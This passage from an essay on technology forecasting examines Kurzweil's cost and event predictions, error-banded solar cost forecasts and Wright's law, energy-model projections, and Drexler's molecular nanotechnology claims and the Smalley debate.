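Most of the error came from Kurzweil's assumption that the doublings would come faster and faster. If an instruction counts as one calculation, $1,000 bought about 3.5 billion calculations per second in 2005. Fifteen yearly doublings turn that into 1.2 × 10¹⁴, only about three times what the graphics card delivered, so reaching 10¹⁶ required the doubling time to keep shrinking. Kurzweil expected this because, by his account, it had already shrunk from three years in 1900 to one year in 2005. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* supports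 him about the past. It found that every relevant measure had improved faster than exponentially over a long enough span, though it could not determine which curve fitted best and questioned whether the trends could last. In AI Impacts' data for 2011 to 2017, the cheapest hardware was improving at a rate that would make it ten times cheaper in 10 to 16 years. With yearly doubling, that would take a little over three years.

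Whether the trend has slowed is disputed. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* extends Kurzweil's chart to 2023 and finds the trend essentially unbroken, while other estimates have price-performance doubling every two or three years. The answer depends heavily on what counts as a calculation. A $999 card that Nvidia released in January 2025 does about 56 trillion single-precision operations per second, but Nvidia also advertised 1,801 trillion much cruder operations that AI programs can use. Even the second figure is less than a fifth of the 10¹⁶ forecast for five years earlier.

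### The price of sequencing DNA

Sequencing is the best test of the three, because the US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked costs at the centres it funds. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) republishes the series, which covers 2001 to 2022 and is not adjusted for inflation.

Kurzweil said that the cost of sequencing a base pair had fallen from $10 in 1990 to 2 cents in 2004. The institute's figure for 2004 was much lower, about a tenth of a cent, probably because the institute counts raw machine output, while laboratories read each stretch of DNA several times before they trust the result. A fairer comparison starts from the institute's figures for mid-2005 and applies the yearly halving that Kurzweil (2007) claimed for both genetic data and electronics.

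| | Cost in 2005 | 2012, if halving yearly | 2012, actual | 2022, if halving yearly | 2022, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million raw bases | $899 | $7 | $0.07 | $0.007 | $0.006 |
| A human genome | $16 million | $126,000 | About $6,000 | $123 | $525 |

For 2012, the year Kurzweil named, a forecast made in 2005 at his rate would have been 100 times too high for the cost of raw bases and about 20 times too high for the cost of a genome. Genomes became cheaper more slowly because the new machines read shorter fragments and so had to read each stretch more times. For 2022, the same forecast would have been almost exactly right for raw bases and about four times too low for a genome.

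The reason is one abrupt change around the start of 2008, when the institute's centres switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. Between July 2007 and July 2008, the cost of a million raw bases fell from $496 to about $8. A 2010 article in Physics Today reported that sequencing had far outpaced Moore's law and that its growth showed no signs of slowing. Extending the fall of the previous two years would have given a cost of under $2 per genome by January 2015, but the actual cost was about $4,000.

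Progress had slowed sharply by 2012. Rob Carlson, in *Time for New DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Cost Curves*, attributed this mainly to one company, Illumina, which dominated the market and had no reason to cut prices until a serious competitor appeared. If Carlson is right, thousands of laboratories shared an error with a single source, which the gas analogy rules out. Carlson's own forecast came into doubt when, in the spring and summer of 2015, the institute's cost for a genome fell by two thirds in three months, apparently because its centres had adopted a new Illumina machine.

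The institute's series stops in 2022. In early 2025 the sequencing company Ultima Genomics was advertising a genome for $80, but such prices usually leave out labour and equipment. The institute includes both, so these prices can't be used to extend its series.

### The resolution of brain scans

Kurzweil told the Council on Foreign Relations that the spatial resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year. This could refer to volume or to length. A magazine article from 2000, which mez (2001) quoted on a mailing list in *trends in brain imaging*, describes the doubling as "per unit volume". In that case, nine doublings between 2005 and 2014 would make the smallest visible cube 512 times smaller in volume and eight times smaller along each side. An ordinary 1 mm research scan would improve to about 0.125 mm. If the doubling applies to length, it would improve to about 0.002 mm.

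Neither happened. Future Timeline's *BigBrain* (2013) still gives 1 mm as typical for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The article also reports a brain map with a resolution of 0.02 mm, but scientists made it by cutting a dead brain into thousands of slices. The best scanners had finer resolution than typical ones, as they already had before Kurzweil spoke. On the same mailing list, Leitl (2001) guessed that the best MRI of a human head could resolve about 0.25 mm within a slice. In 2024, French researchers published images with a resolution of 0.2 mm within slices 1 mm thick, taken with an exceptionally powerful scanner.

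Physics makes this kind of progress difficult. The signal from each small cube of brain is proportional to its volume, so halving the cube's sides cuts the signal to an eighth. Averaging repeated scans reduces noise only with the square root of the scanning time, so recovering the lost clarity takes 64 times as long, and a living person has to keep still during the scans.

Kurzweil's chart may have hidden this by joining different machines into one line. The notes to *Resolution of Noninvasive Brain Scanning* list its sources as an economist's book on CT (X-ray) scanners, the head of a medical company, and a 2000 paper about an experimental MRI magnet. A line that runs from early commercial scanners to a laboratory record will be steeper than a line for either commercial or laboratory machines alone. Kurzweil also said in the 2005 lecture that the latest scanners could already show individual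 connections between neurons without surgery. Those connections are about a thousandth of a millimetre across, so he can't have been describing a scan of a whole living human brain. "Resolution" is not much more precise than "reliable weather forecasts" unless the prediction defines what the scanner must be able to scan.

### The predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil has also made many dated predictions of the kind he says are hard to make. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and 2019. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, organised volunteers to grade the predictions for both years on a five-step scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle.

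Armstrong and colleagues split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave nine volunteers the list in random order. The volunteers made 531 assessments and counted a prediction as correct if it had come true by 2011. For the 2019 predictions, 34 graders made 3,078 assessments of 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages for this second round.

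| Verdict | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

One volunteer supplied almost a third of the 2009 assessments, but giving each volunteer equal weight changes the results by only about a percentage point. The 2009 predictions probably did better partly because they had two extra years of grace. Kurzweil's own reviews of them were far more generous, with scores of 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Some of that gap may come from unclear writing. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that a reader who misunderstands a prediction grades a more or less random statement, and most such statements about the future are false.

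Armstrong and colleagues call 42% impressive for predictions that were often quite specific, but admit this is hard to judge in hindsight. The 2019 prediction that the graders rated highest was that a human underclass would still be an issue, which a forecast of no change would also have got right. The graders unanimously rejected five predictions, all about lifelike virtual presence or touch. Two others, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, arguably came true a year late because of the pandemic. The technology had been ready for years, but most people had preferred to meet in person.

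Kurzweil's record does not establish that costs are predictable and events are not, even though his price of a MIPS was right to within a factor of two and his predictions for 2019 scored only 24%. Armstrong and colleagues come close to that conclusion when they treat the 2009 results as a validation of his exponential trends and advise readers to trust his model more than his judgement. But Kurzweil chose the three quantities as showpieces, while the volunteers graded everything they could extract from the book. The quantities also had horizons of five to nine years, against ten and twenty for the events. If being within a factor of two counts as success, only one of the three quantities passes, which is no better than the events of 2009.

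Cost predictions have one clear advantage because their errors have a size and a direction. Anyone can calculate that sequencing in 2012 cost a hundredth of what yearly halving implied, and then look for the cause. Kurzweil also predicted that by 2019 "a student's not having a computer is rarely an issue". The 34 graders disagreed about that statement more than about any other, and they had no record from which to measure how far off it was.

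## Solar panels: forecasting a cost with error bars

When Kurzweil's rate for DNA sequencing turned out to be wrong by a factor of 100, nobody could say how surprising the error was, because he had given no range. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out what range such a forecast should have. They took the cost histories of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, extended the trends from many points in the past, and measured how far the results were from the actual costs. Then they forecast the price of solar panels from 2013 to 2030, and enough of those years have passed to check the forecast.

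### A random walk with a trend

The method uses the logarithm of cost, so that a fall from $10 to $9 counts the same as a fall from $1 to 90 cents. Write *y* for the natural logarithm of a product's cost, adjusted for inflation. Each year it changes by a steady amount plus a random shock:

*y*(this year) = *y*(last year) + μ + *n*

The steady amount, μ, is the drift. A drift of −0.10 means cost falls by about 9.5% a year. The shocks, *n*, average zero, and their standard deviation, *K*, is the volatility. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift.

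The more common approach is to fit a straight line through past log costs, which gives a different forecast from the random walk after a shock. Suppose a silicon shortage leaves panel prices 30% above the line. A forecaster using the line expects the price to fall back to it. In a random walk the shock is permanent, so the forecast starts from the higher price and continues with the same drift. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

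Estimating the drift requires only the first and last prices, because the prices in between cancel out when the yearly changes in log cost are averaged. If a product cost $100 five years ago and costs $61 now, its log cost has fallen by 0.49, so the drift is about −0.10 a year. The central forecast for *T* years ahead is today's log cost plus *T* times the drift.

This forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive, and *T* independent shocks with variance *K*² have a total variance of *K*²*T*. The estimated drift will also be somewhat wrong. It is an average of *m* noisy yearly changes, so its variance is *K*²/*m*, and the forecast multiplies the mistake by *T*, which multiplies the variance by *T*². Adding the two gives the variance of the forecast error:

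*K*²(*T* + *T*²/*m*)

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from future shocks when the history is long and the horizon is short. But with five years of history and a 20-year horizon, error in the estimated drift contributes four times as much as the shocks.

### What a confident forecast looks like

Take a product whose log cost has fallen by 0.10 a year for 30 years, with a volatility of 0.15. The forecast for 15 years ahead is:

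- central forecast: *e*^(−0.10 × 15) = 0.22, or 22% of today's cost
- variance: 0.15² × (15 + 15²/30) = 0.51, so the standard deviation is 0.71
- one standard deviation either way: *e*^(−1.5 − 0.71) to *e*^(−1.5 + 0.71), or 11% to 45% of today's cost

There is about a two-thirds chance that the cost will end up in that band. A 95% band runs from 6% to 90% of today's cost. If the model is right, there is a 98% chance that the cost will be lower in 15 years than it is today. But the chance that it will be below a fifth of today's cost is 44%, so the forecast is not much more useful than a coin toss to a planner whose project is profitable only below that level.

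### Testing the ranges on the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts, which use only the data up to some past date to predict what followed. They based each forecast on only six years of prices, to leave as many later years as possible for the test. They made 6,391 forecasts, starting from every year they could and looking up to 20 years ahead.

Most of the cost histories were too short to test the formula on individually, so the test pooled errors across products. Raw errors aren't comparable, because some products have much steadier prices than others. Neoprene rubber had a volatility of 0.02 and transistors 0.24. For a ten-year forecast from five yearly changes, the formula gives a typical error of 0.11 in the log cost of neoprene and 1.3 in that of transistors. An error of 0.2 is large for neoprene but small for transistors. Dividing each error by the formula's typical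 error for that forecast puts them all on one scale. If the model is right, the scaled errors follow the same distribution for every product and horizon.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because good years tend to follow good years, so the shocks cancel less than independent ones would. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each year's change include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. Setting θ to 0.63 matched the errors at almost every horizon and nearly doubled the variance of long forecasts. In the example above, the one-standard-deviation band widens to 9–58%, and the chance that the product gets more expensive rises from 2% to 6%.

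They chose θ = 0.63 because it fitted the errors. When they estimated θ from the cost histories, the average was only about 0.25, which their tests rejected as too low. The larger value probably compensates for other things the model leaves out. Fitting one number to thousands of forecasts carries little risk of overfitting, but the same number may not suit other technologies.

There is also less evidence for long-range forecasts than the total suggests. The lengths of the histories imply that about 2,000 of the 6,391 forecasts were for ten or more years ahead. Only nine technologies have records long enough for a 20-year hindcast, and 54 of the 121 forecasts at that horizon are for American milk. Giving every technology equal weight did not change the overall pattern. Beyond 11 years, the forecasts showed signs of bias, with progress somewhat slower than predicted.

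### The solar forecast so far

A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and 82 cents in 2013. Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15 from yearly prices over the last 33 years of that period. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the cost of panels in 2023 at $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars, or about 23 cents a watt in 2013 dollars. By 2025 Chinese manufacturers were exporting panels for around 10 cents a watt, or about 7 cents in 2013 dollars. The ranges in this table follow from the 2015 formula and its published settings.

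| Price per watt, 2013 dollars | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | $0.30 | $0.25 |
| One standard deviation either way | $0.15–0.62 | $0.11–0.56 |
| 95% range | $0.07–1.26 | $0.05–1.23 |
| Actual | $0.23 | About $0.07 (Chinese exports) |
| Baseline of no change | $0.82 | $0.82 |

The central forecast for 2023 was too high by a factor of 1.3, which is excellent for a ten-year forecast. The baseline was too high by a factor of 3.5. The central forecast for 2025 was too high by a factor of more than three, and a price that low had only about a 7% chance under the model. But the Chinese export price exaggerates the fall. Buyers in the United States, who faced tariffs, paid more than twice as much, and several of the largest Chinese manufacturers were losing money. A world average would be closer to the forecast.

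Baumgärtner and Farmer report that the method's forecasts for renewable energy have typically stayed within their 95% ranges. That is a weak test on its own, because the ranges are so wide that the price of 82 cents would also have fallen within them in both years. The method's central forecast came much closer to the actual price than the baseline did, which is better evidence for the method.

Panels are also a shrinking part of the cost of solar power. In 2023 the rest of an installation, including mounting, wiring, labour and permits, cost $300 to $900 per kilowatt, so even free panels would have cut the total by less than half. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that these other costs had fallen about as fast as panel costs, by roughly 12% a year. Wind turbines had become cheaper by about 4% a year, but the other costs of a wind farm had not fallen in decades, perhaps because bigger turbines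 are harder to install. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, which a forecast that only extended the trend in total cost would not show.

### Wright's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law generalises this to other products. If *x* is the logarithm of everything produced so far, then

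*y* = *y*₀ + ω*x*

where ω is negative for a product that gets cheaper with experience. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated ω at −0.38 for solar panels. Each doubling of cumulative production therefore multiplies the price by 2^(−0.38) = 0.77, a fall of 23%.

Lafond and colleagues tested Wright's law with hindcasts on 51 of the same technologies and compared it with the general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls steadily over time. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though its hindcasts used the true figures for later production, which no real forecaster would have.

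The two laws give such similar results because production tends to grow exponentially. Cumulative production grows even more smoothly, since one bad year barely changes the total. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by *r* a year, Wright's law implies that log cost changes by ω*r* a year. For solar panels, ω was −0.38 and *r* was 0.318, which gives −0.121. Lafond and colleagues also got −0.121 when they measured the drift directly, so we can hardly tell from the history of solar panels up to then which law is right.

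They will diverge when growth slows, and a forecaster who uses Wright's law then has to predict production as well. Suppose the logarithm of cumulative production rises by 0.22 a year for 15 years instead of the 0.32 the forecaster assumed. The forecast of log cost is then too low by 0.38 × 0.10 × 15 = 0.57, so panels are 77% more expensive than forecast, even without random shocks.

Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth must eventually slow. Their central forecast for solar electricity in 2050 is $8 per megawatt-hour if the cost trend over time continues, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible slowdowns in growth. The average across countries was $97 in 2022, so the difference between the forecasts is small compared with the fall that both predict.

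Whether production causes costs to fall matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels. If it does, subsidies today make panels cheaper later, but if costs fall with time anyway, the government could wait. Lafond and colleagues caution that nobody has established the cause. Lower prices also increase sales, which would produce the same correlation between production and cost.

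### What the energy models expected

Governments have relied much more on large energy models than on trend lines. Many of the scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses come from integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries, has its own model.

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. The cost actually fell 15% a year. An installation that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 under the average projection and more than $54 under the most optimistic one, but it cost about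 $20.

The real cost fell outside all 2,905 scenarios, including those with the most aggressive climate policies. Modellers can object that they meant the scenarios as projections of what would happen under certain policies, not as forecasts. That would be a good defence if the real cost had fallen within the scenarios' range.

Part of the error came from failing to foresee how much solar would be installed. World solar capacity grew from about 40 gigawatts at the end of 2010 to more than 700 at the end of 2020, a little over four doublings. If whole installations get cheaper at the rate Lafond and colleagues found for panels, that much growth cuts the cost by about two thirds, so someone who had foreseen the installations and applied Wright's law would have predicted most of the actual 80% fall.

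Many of the models did use Wright's law, but their builders capped how fast solar could grow and set floors below which its cost could never fall. Actual costs have repeatedly fallen below those floors, and Way and colleagues know of no evidence that supported them. The limits kept models that choose the cheapest plan with perfect foresight from building solar impossibly fast, but they all pushed the results towards slower growth and higher costs.

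In 2010 Farmer and a co-author published a forecast of solar costs in 2020, using a simple version of Wright's law. According to Way and colleagues, it was far more accurate than any projection from the IEA or the integrated assessment models at the time. A single success could be luck, but nobody could have adjusted this forecast to fit the outcome, as can happen with a hindcast.

The newer models are better. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their forecasts with about 570 scenarios from the IPCC's latest database. To keep errors about deployment out of the comparison, they calculated what solar would cost at each scenario's 2040 capacity. Still, 85% of the scenarios had costs above their central forecast, mainly because many started from out-of-date costs. With the starting costs corrected, most of the scenarios agreed with the central forecast. The deployment figures were even more out of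 date, and several scenarios had less solar capacity in 2040 than the world already has.

### Forecasting how many panels people will install

The case for trend lines is less clear for deployment. Farmer and Lafond noted in 2015 that if solar energy kept growing at its past rate, it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 it supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity was only about a fifth of the energy people used, so the extrapolation will be far too high. They did warn that they had no good error estimates for it and that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend.

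They contrasted it with an IEA scenario, optimistic about renewables, in which solar panels generate 16% of electricity in 2050. That now looks too low, since solar had already reached 7% in 2024. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) describes such underestimates of the main clean technologies as systematic.

The usual remedy is an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off as the market fills. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, fitted one family of S-curves to 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones. When they tested the method on past data, its central forecasts were typically right to within a factor of two, even decades ahead and when a technology had reached only 5% of its eventual use. Their central forecast for solar in 2050 is about 85,000 terawatt-hours a year,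 with a 90% range from 18,000 to 290,000. The world generated about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity from all sources in 2024.

The top of that range is 16 times the bottom. Way and colleagues' 95% range for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is similarly wide, from $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour in a scenario where the world quickly abandons fossil fuels. By this measure, deployment is no harder to predict than cost, but the cost method has been tested against a decade of real outcomes and the new deployment method against almost none. The 120 technologies in the deployment test were also all mature, so it left out any that stalled early.

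Researchers disagree about whether fitted S-curves are suitable for forecasting solar and wind growth, since governments can speed up or stop that growth by changing subsidies and planning rules. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026) reports hindcasts in which measures of the current phase of growth predicted better than either fitted S-curves or year-on-year trends.

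### Nuclear power and the choice of technologies

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells were first put to practical use on a satellite in 1958. The cost of American nuclear power then generally rose by a factor of two or three, while solar panels became more than two thousand times cheaper. For several decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

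The random walk does not assume that new technologies always get cheaper, so it is consistent with nuclear power, which did not. Applied to nuclear power's cost history, the formula would have given a positive drift and a forecast of rising costs, which is closer to what happened than the experts' forecasts were. But no one could have used the formula in 1958 to predict whether solar panels or nuclear power would become cheap.

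The choice of the 53 is a more serious problem. Farmer and Lafond selected them by testing each cost history over its full length, including the years the hindcasts were supposed to predict. A forecaster in 1970 could not have excluded a product because its cost would stop falling in 1980. The remaining histories include some abrupt changes of trend, but the test was still easier than real forecasting.

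The original 66 technologies were not typical either. They came from a search of published studies, and people publish cost curves mainly for products that succeeded. Lafond and colleagues, who used nearly the same data, acknowledge a strong sample bias. Way and colleagues write that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant, whereas costs were clearly falling for four fifths of this sample. Many of the cost histories are for chemicals and come from a book published in 1972, so they end just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the price of the raw material for most plastics. That price rise might have been the hardest test.

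Farmer and Lafond checked their result by dropping half of the technologies at random, and it held. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a few products, but the check can't correct a bias that affects the whole collection. *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, by Baumgartner, Way and colleagues, warns against biased data and overfitting in this kind of work generally. Farmer co-wrote that article and most of the other work on cost trends described here, so an independent test on different technologies would be valuable.

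A defender of the method can reasonably reply that it only has to work for products whose costs have been falling for some time, and that forecasters can identify those products. Solar panels were such a product in 2013. But a long trend can still end, and the hindcasts probably understate that risk.

The formula can't forecast the cost of a product that nobody has sold yet, because it needs several years of prices. Even the solar data behind the 2013 forecast begin only around 1980, more than twenty years after the satellite. Borrowing a drift from another technology doesn't solve the problem, because drifts vary too much among the 53 technologies. Carbon black, a pigment and filler for tyres, had a drift of −0.01, which would leave a new product at 86% of its starting cost after 15 years. DNA sequencing's drift of −0.84 would make the product about 300,000 times cheaper over the same period.

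## Molecular nanotechnology: predicting what is possible without a date

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, made forecasts about machines that nobody had built. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he described assemblers, machines that would build products by placing molecules one at a time in chosen positions. *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his doctoral thesis, worked out how well such machines could perform and how a desktop factory might combine them. Drexler relied on physics because there was no existing product whose cost trend he could extend.

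### What Drexler calculated

*Nanosystems* gives figures for machines made of diamond-like materials, including:

- strength: parts that withstand a pull of 50 gigapascals, about 25 times what strong steel cable can take
- speed: over a million chemical steps per second in each device
- output: a one-kilogram product in under 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours
- computing: 10¹⁶ instructions per second for each watt of power

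A device that places one atom per step handles ten billion atoms in 10,000 seconds. If each device, together with its share of the rest of the factory, contains no more than ten billion atoms, the factory can produce its own weight in that time. The devices are fast because they are small. Drexler argued in 2003 that moving parts a million times smaller can work a million times as fast, in a debate that Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

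Error rates are calculable too, at least in part. Heat makes every tool vibrate, and the typical distance σ that it strays from its intended position follows from

σ² = *k*ᴮ*T*/*k*ₛ

where *T* is the temperature, *k*ᴮ is Boltzmann's constant and *k*ₛ is the stiffness of whatever holds the tool. At room temperature, with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ is 0.020 nanometres. Neighbouring atoms on a diamond surface are about 0.25 nanometres apart, so the tool has to stray by six times its typical distance before it is closer to the wrong atom. For a given neighbour, that happens about three times in ten billion. Doubling the stiffness cuts it to about once in 10¹⁸. With the first tool, a product of a billion atoms has roughly a one-in-four chance of containing a misplaced atom. With the second, the chance is about one in a billion.

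This calculation covers only the tool's position. It doesn't show whether the molecule will react as intended once it is in place, which became the main point of dispute.

### Designing with wide margins

Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes an account in which the method resembles the first, conceptual phase of ordinary design, but aims to find a lower bound on what future technology could do. The engineer doesn't have to beat a competitor or use today's tools, so he can trade performance for certainty. If the strength of a material is uncertain by a factor of two, the design can use parts four times stronger than necessary.

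Drexler, for example, designed a computer with sliding rods that block one another, because mechanical parts were easier to analyse at that scale than electronic ones. *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (Kurzweil, 2003) gives the design's figures as 5 cubic nanometres per switch and 20 billion operations a second. A later engineer would probably prefer electronics, but the argument requires only one design that works.

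Margins protect a design against the kinds of errors the engineer has thought of. But making a part four times as strong as it needs to be doesn't help if nobody can find a reaction that makes it.

The method also leaves out who will build the machines, how they will get there from today's tools, and when. In Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson praises *Nanosystems* and expects little in it to be very wrong, but points out that the physics is consistent with centuries of steady progress. Hanson guessed that the world had come 10 to 30% of the way in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, and had one to three centuries to go. At a constant pace the rest would take 63 to 243 years, which is close to his range. His percentages can't be checked, though, because nobody has defined the distance they refer to.

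Drexler did sometimes give dates, and they were wrong. In a 1993 WIRED forecast archived by Elon University, he predicted that devices would shrink to molecular dimensions around 2015, and that with such devices "a million modern supercomputers could fit in your pocket." In 2015, Intel's transistors had gates about 20 nanometres long, many times the size of a small molecule, and a good phone was at best a few times as fast as the fastest supercomputer of 1993. Bayesian Investor's *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022) reports that *Engines of Creation* put assemblers 30 years away, and attributes the miss to the lack of any effort like the Manhattan Project. That may be right, but it means the date depended on predicting what governments would do as much as on predicting the technology. Drexler has since almost stopped giving dates, according to a commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on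 AI*.

### The exchange with Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in Scientific American in 2001 that assemblers were physically impossible. He said an assembler would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit around the reaction. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger and not come off.

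Drexler replied in an open letter, which Chemical & Engineering News printed in December 2003 with three further letters. He wrote that he had never proposed fingers that hold single atoms. His machines would bring a reactive molecule to the right spot, and its atoms would not need to be held because they stay bonded to their neighbours. He added that enzymes and ribosomes also work without such fingers.

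Smalley responded to the comparison with enzymes by arguing that they work only in water and cannot make a crystal of silicon, steel or copper. To get an enzyme's precision without water, he said, Drexler would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded people for centuries.

Drexler answered that his factories contained no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until needed. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could change the conditions or choose something else to make. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, because the outcome depends on how all their atoms move, and a robot arm controls only a few of those movements. He expected the reactions that worked reliably to form "a very, very short list".

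The fat-fingers objection fails against what Drexler had proposed, and Smalley overstated the case about water. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of American nanotechnology research, notes that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis doesn't operate in watery surroundings. Smalley's objection about the short list is much better. Drexler replied that a designer can always choose another target, which conceded that some reactions will fail, but he didn't indicate how many will work. Anyone could count the reactions that work, but neither man suggested doing so.

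The council's committee found the idea hard to evaluate because so few experiments had tested it. It accepted that people could calculate error rates, speeds and efficiencies, but concluded that the levels eventually attained could not be "reliably predicted". The committee added that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it.

### From diamond to silicon

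Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two followers of Drexler, started the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s to work towards a real factory. They planned to begin by placing pairs of carbon atoms on diamond. A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined one of the group's simulations in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023). In the simulation, a germanium-tipped tool carries a carbon pair down to the surface. The pair bonds readily to the diamond, but it is more likely to come away with the tool than to stay, because that takes less energy. Placement failed in four of five simulated attempts with the germanium tip and in all of them with a silicon tip. Two tools that touched could also fuse.

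In a later simulation by the same school, the germanium tool worked every time. titotal doubted this result, and no experiment settled the question. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham who had criticised the proposals in 2004 and then agreed to test them, spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurred images. Restoring a damaged microscope tip is very slow on diamond but quick on silicon. His group moved to silicon and used mechanical force to flip a tiny switch there.

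titotal concluded that the research was "fairly dead" and guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate, if they ever came. That assessment missed a company. According to a biography in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a firm called Nanofactory Corporation was already at work in 2008, and the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017. In 2026, under the name CBN Nano Technologies, it published the first results of the kind that the collaboration had wanted, on silicon instead of diamond.

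*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) reports placing carbon pairs at chosen sites and building chains from them step by step. The researchers used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally holds a sharp tip over a flat sample. They inverted this arrangement by putting specially made tool molecules on the flat surface and the silicon to be worked on in place of the tip. A month later, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) described adding carbon to clean silicon and removing silicon atoms from it. Future Timeline (2026) reports that the experiments ran at 4 K (−269°C). Damian Allis, a chemist at the company, had by then worked on the theory for over 22 years.

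These results refute the strongest form of Smalley's objection, because mechanical positioning produced the intended reactions without water or an enzyme. They don't show that many reactions can be produced this way, and they are very far from demonstrating a factory.

### Quantities that someone could have tracked

A roadmap paper from the Foresight Institute (2007), which Drexler co-founded, ties the value of atomically precise manufacturing to the size and complexity of the product and the range of materials. Each of these could have been tracked over time, as could several of Drexler's own figures.

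| Quantity | Drexler's designs | Achieved by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions driven by positioning | Enough to build a factory | Removal of hydrogen, carbon and silicon; addition of carbon pairs |
| Steps per second | Over 1,000,000 | About 0.01 |
| Operating temperature | Room temperature | 4 K for the carbon work |
| Atoms in one product | 5 × 10²⁵ in a kilogram of carbon | Short carbon chains |
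| Computing per watt | 10¹⁶ instructions per second | About 1.6 × 10¹¹ operations per second, on an ordinary graphics card |

The speed figure comes from a different kind of experiment, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) also covers. An AI system slid 37 carbon monoxide molecules across copper into a honeycomb pattern. Techno-Science's *Esta IA constrói um material, molécula por molécula* reports about 900 operations in just over 25 hours, with a person occasionally repairing the tip. In 1989 IBM researchers needed about 22 hours to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, so the trend in speed alone gives little sign of a path to a million steps per second. Automation and scale have improved more. The Oak Ridge system did most of the work unaided, and in 2016 a team in Delft arranged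 more than 8,000 gaps in a layer of chlorine atoms.

The National Research Council calculated that if the smallest features in mass-produced chips kept halving in size every five years, industry would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years. Starting from 90 nanometres in 2006, that trend implies wires about 6 nanometres wide in 2025. The narrowest wires that year were about twice as wide. The trend was a respectable long-range forecast, though of a different route from Drexler's.

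The Nanofactory Collaboration also set dated milestones. It expected to make diamond structures and run many tools in parallel by 2023, and to sell nanofactories by 2030. The first deadlines passed without anyone placing a single carbon pair on diamond. A forecaster could have said in 2003, "By 2015 a laboratory will place ten carbon pairs at chosen sites by mechanical force, with at least nine successes in ten attempts." That forecast would have failed, providing useful evidence long before anyone could judge the nanofactory itself.

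### Can a claim without a date be wrong?

One working nanofactory would prove Drexler right, but forty years without one do not prove him wrong, because his forecast, like that of the handheld telephone, has no date. The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out in the 1930s that the same asymmetry holds for any claim that something exists, if the claim gives no time or place.

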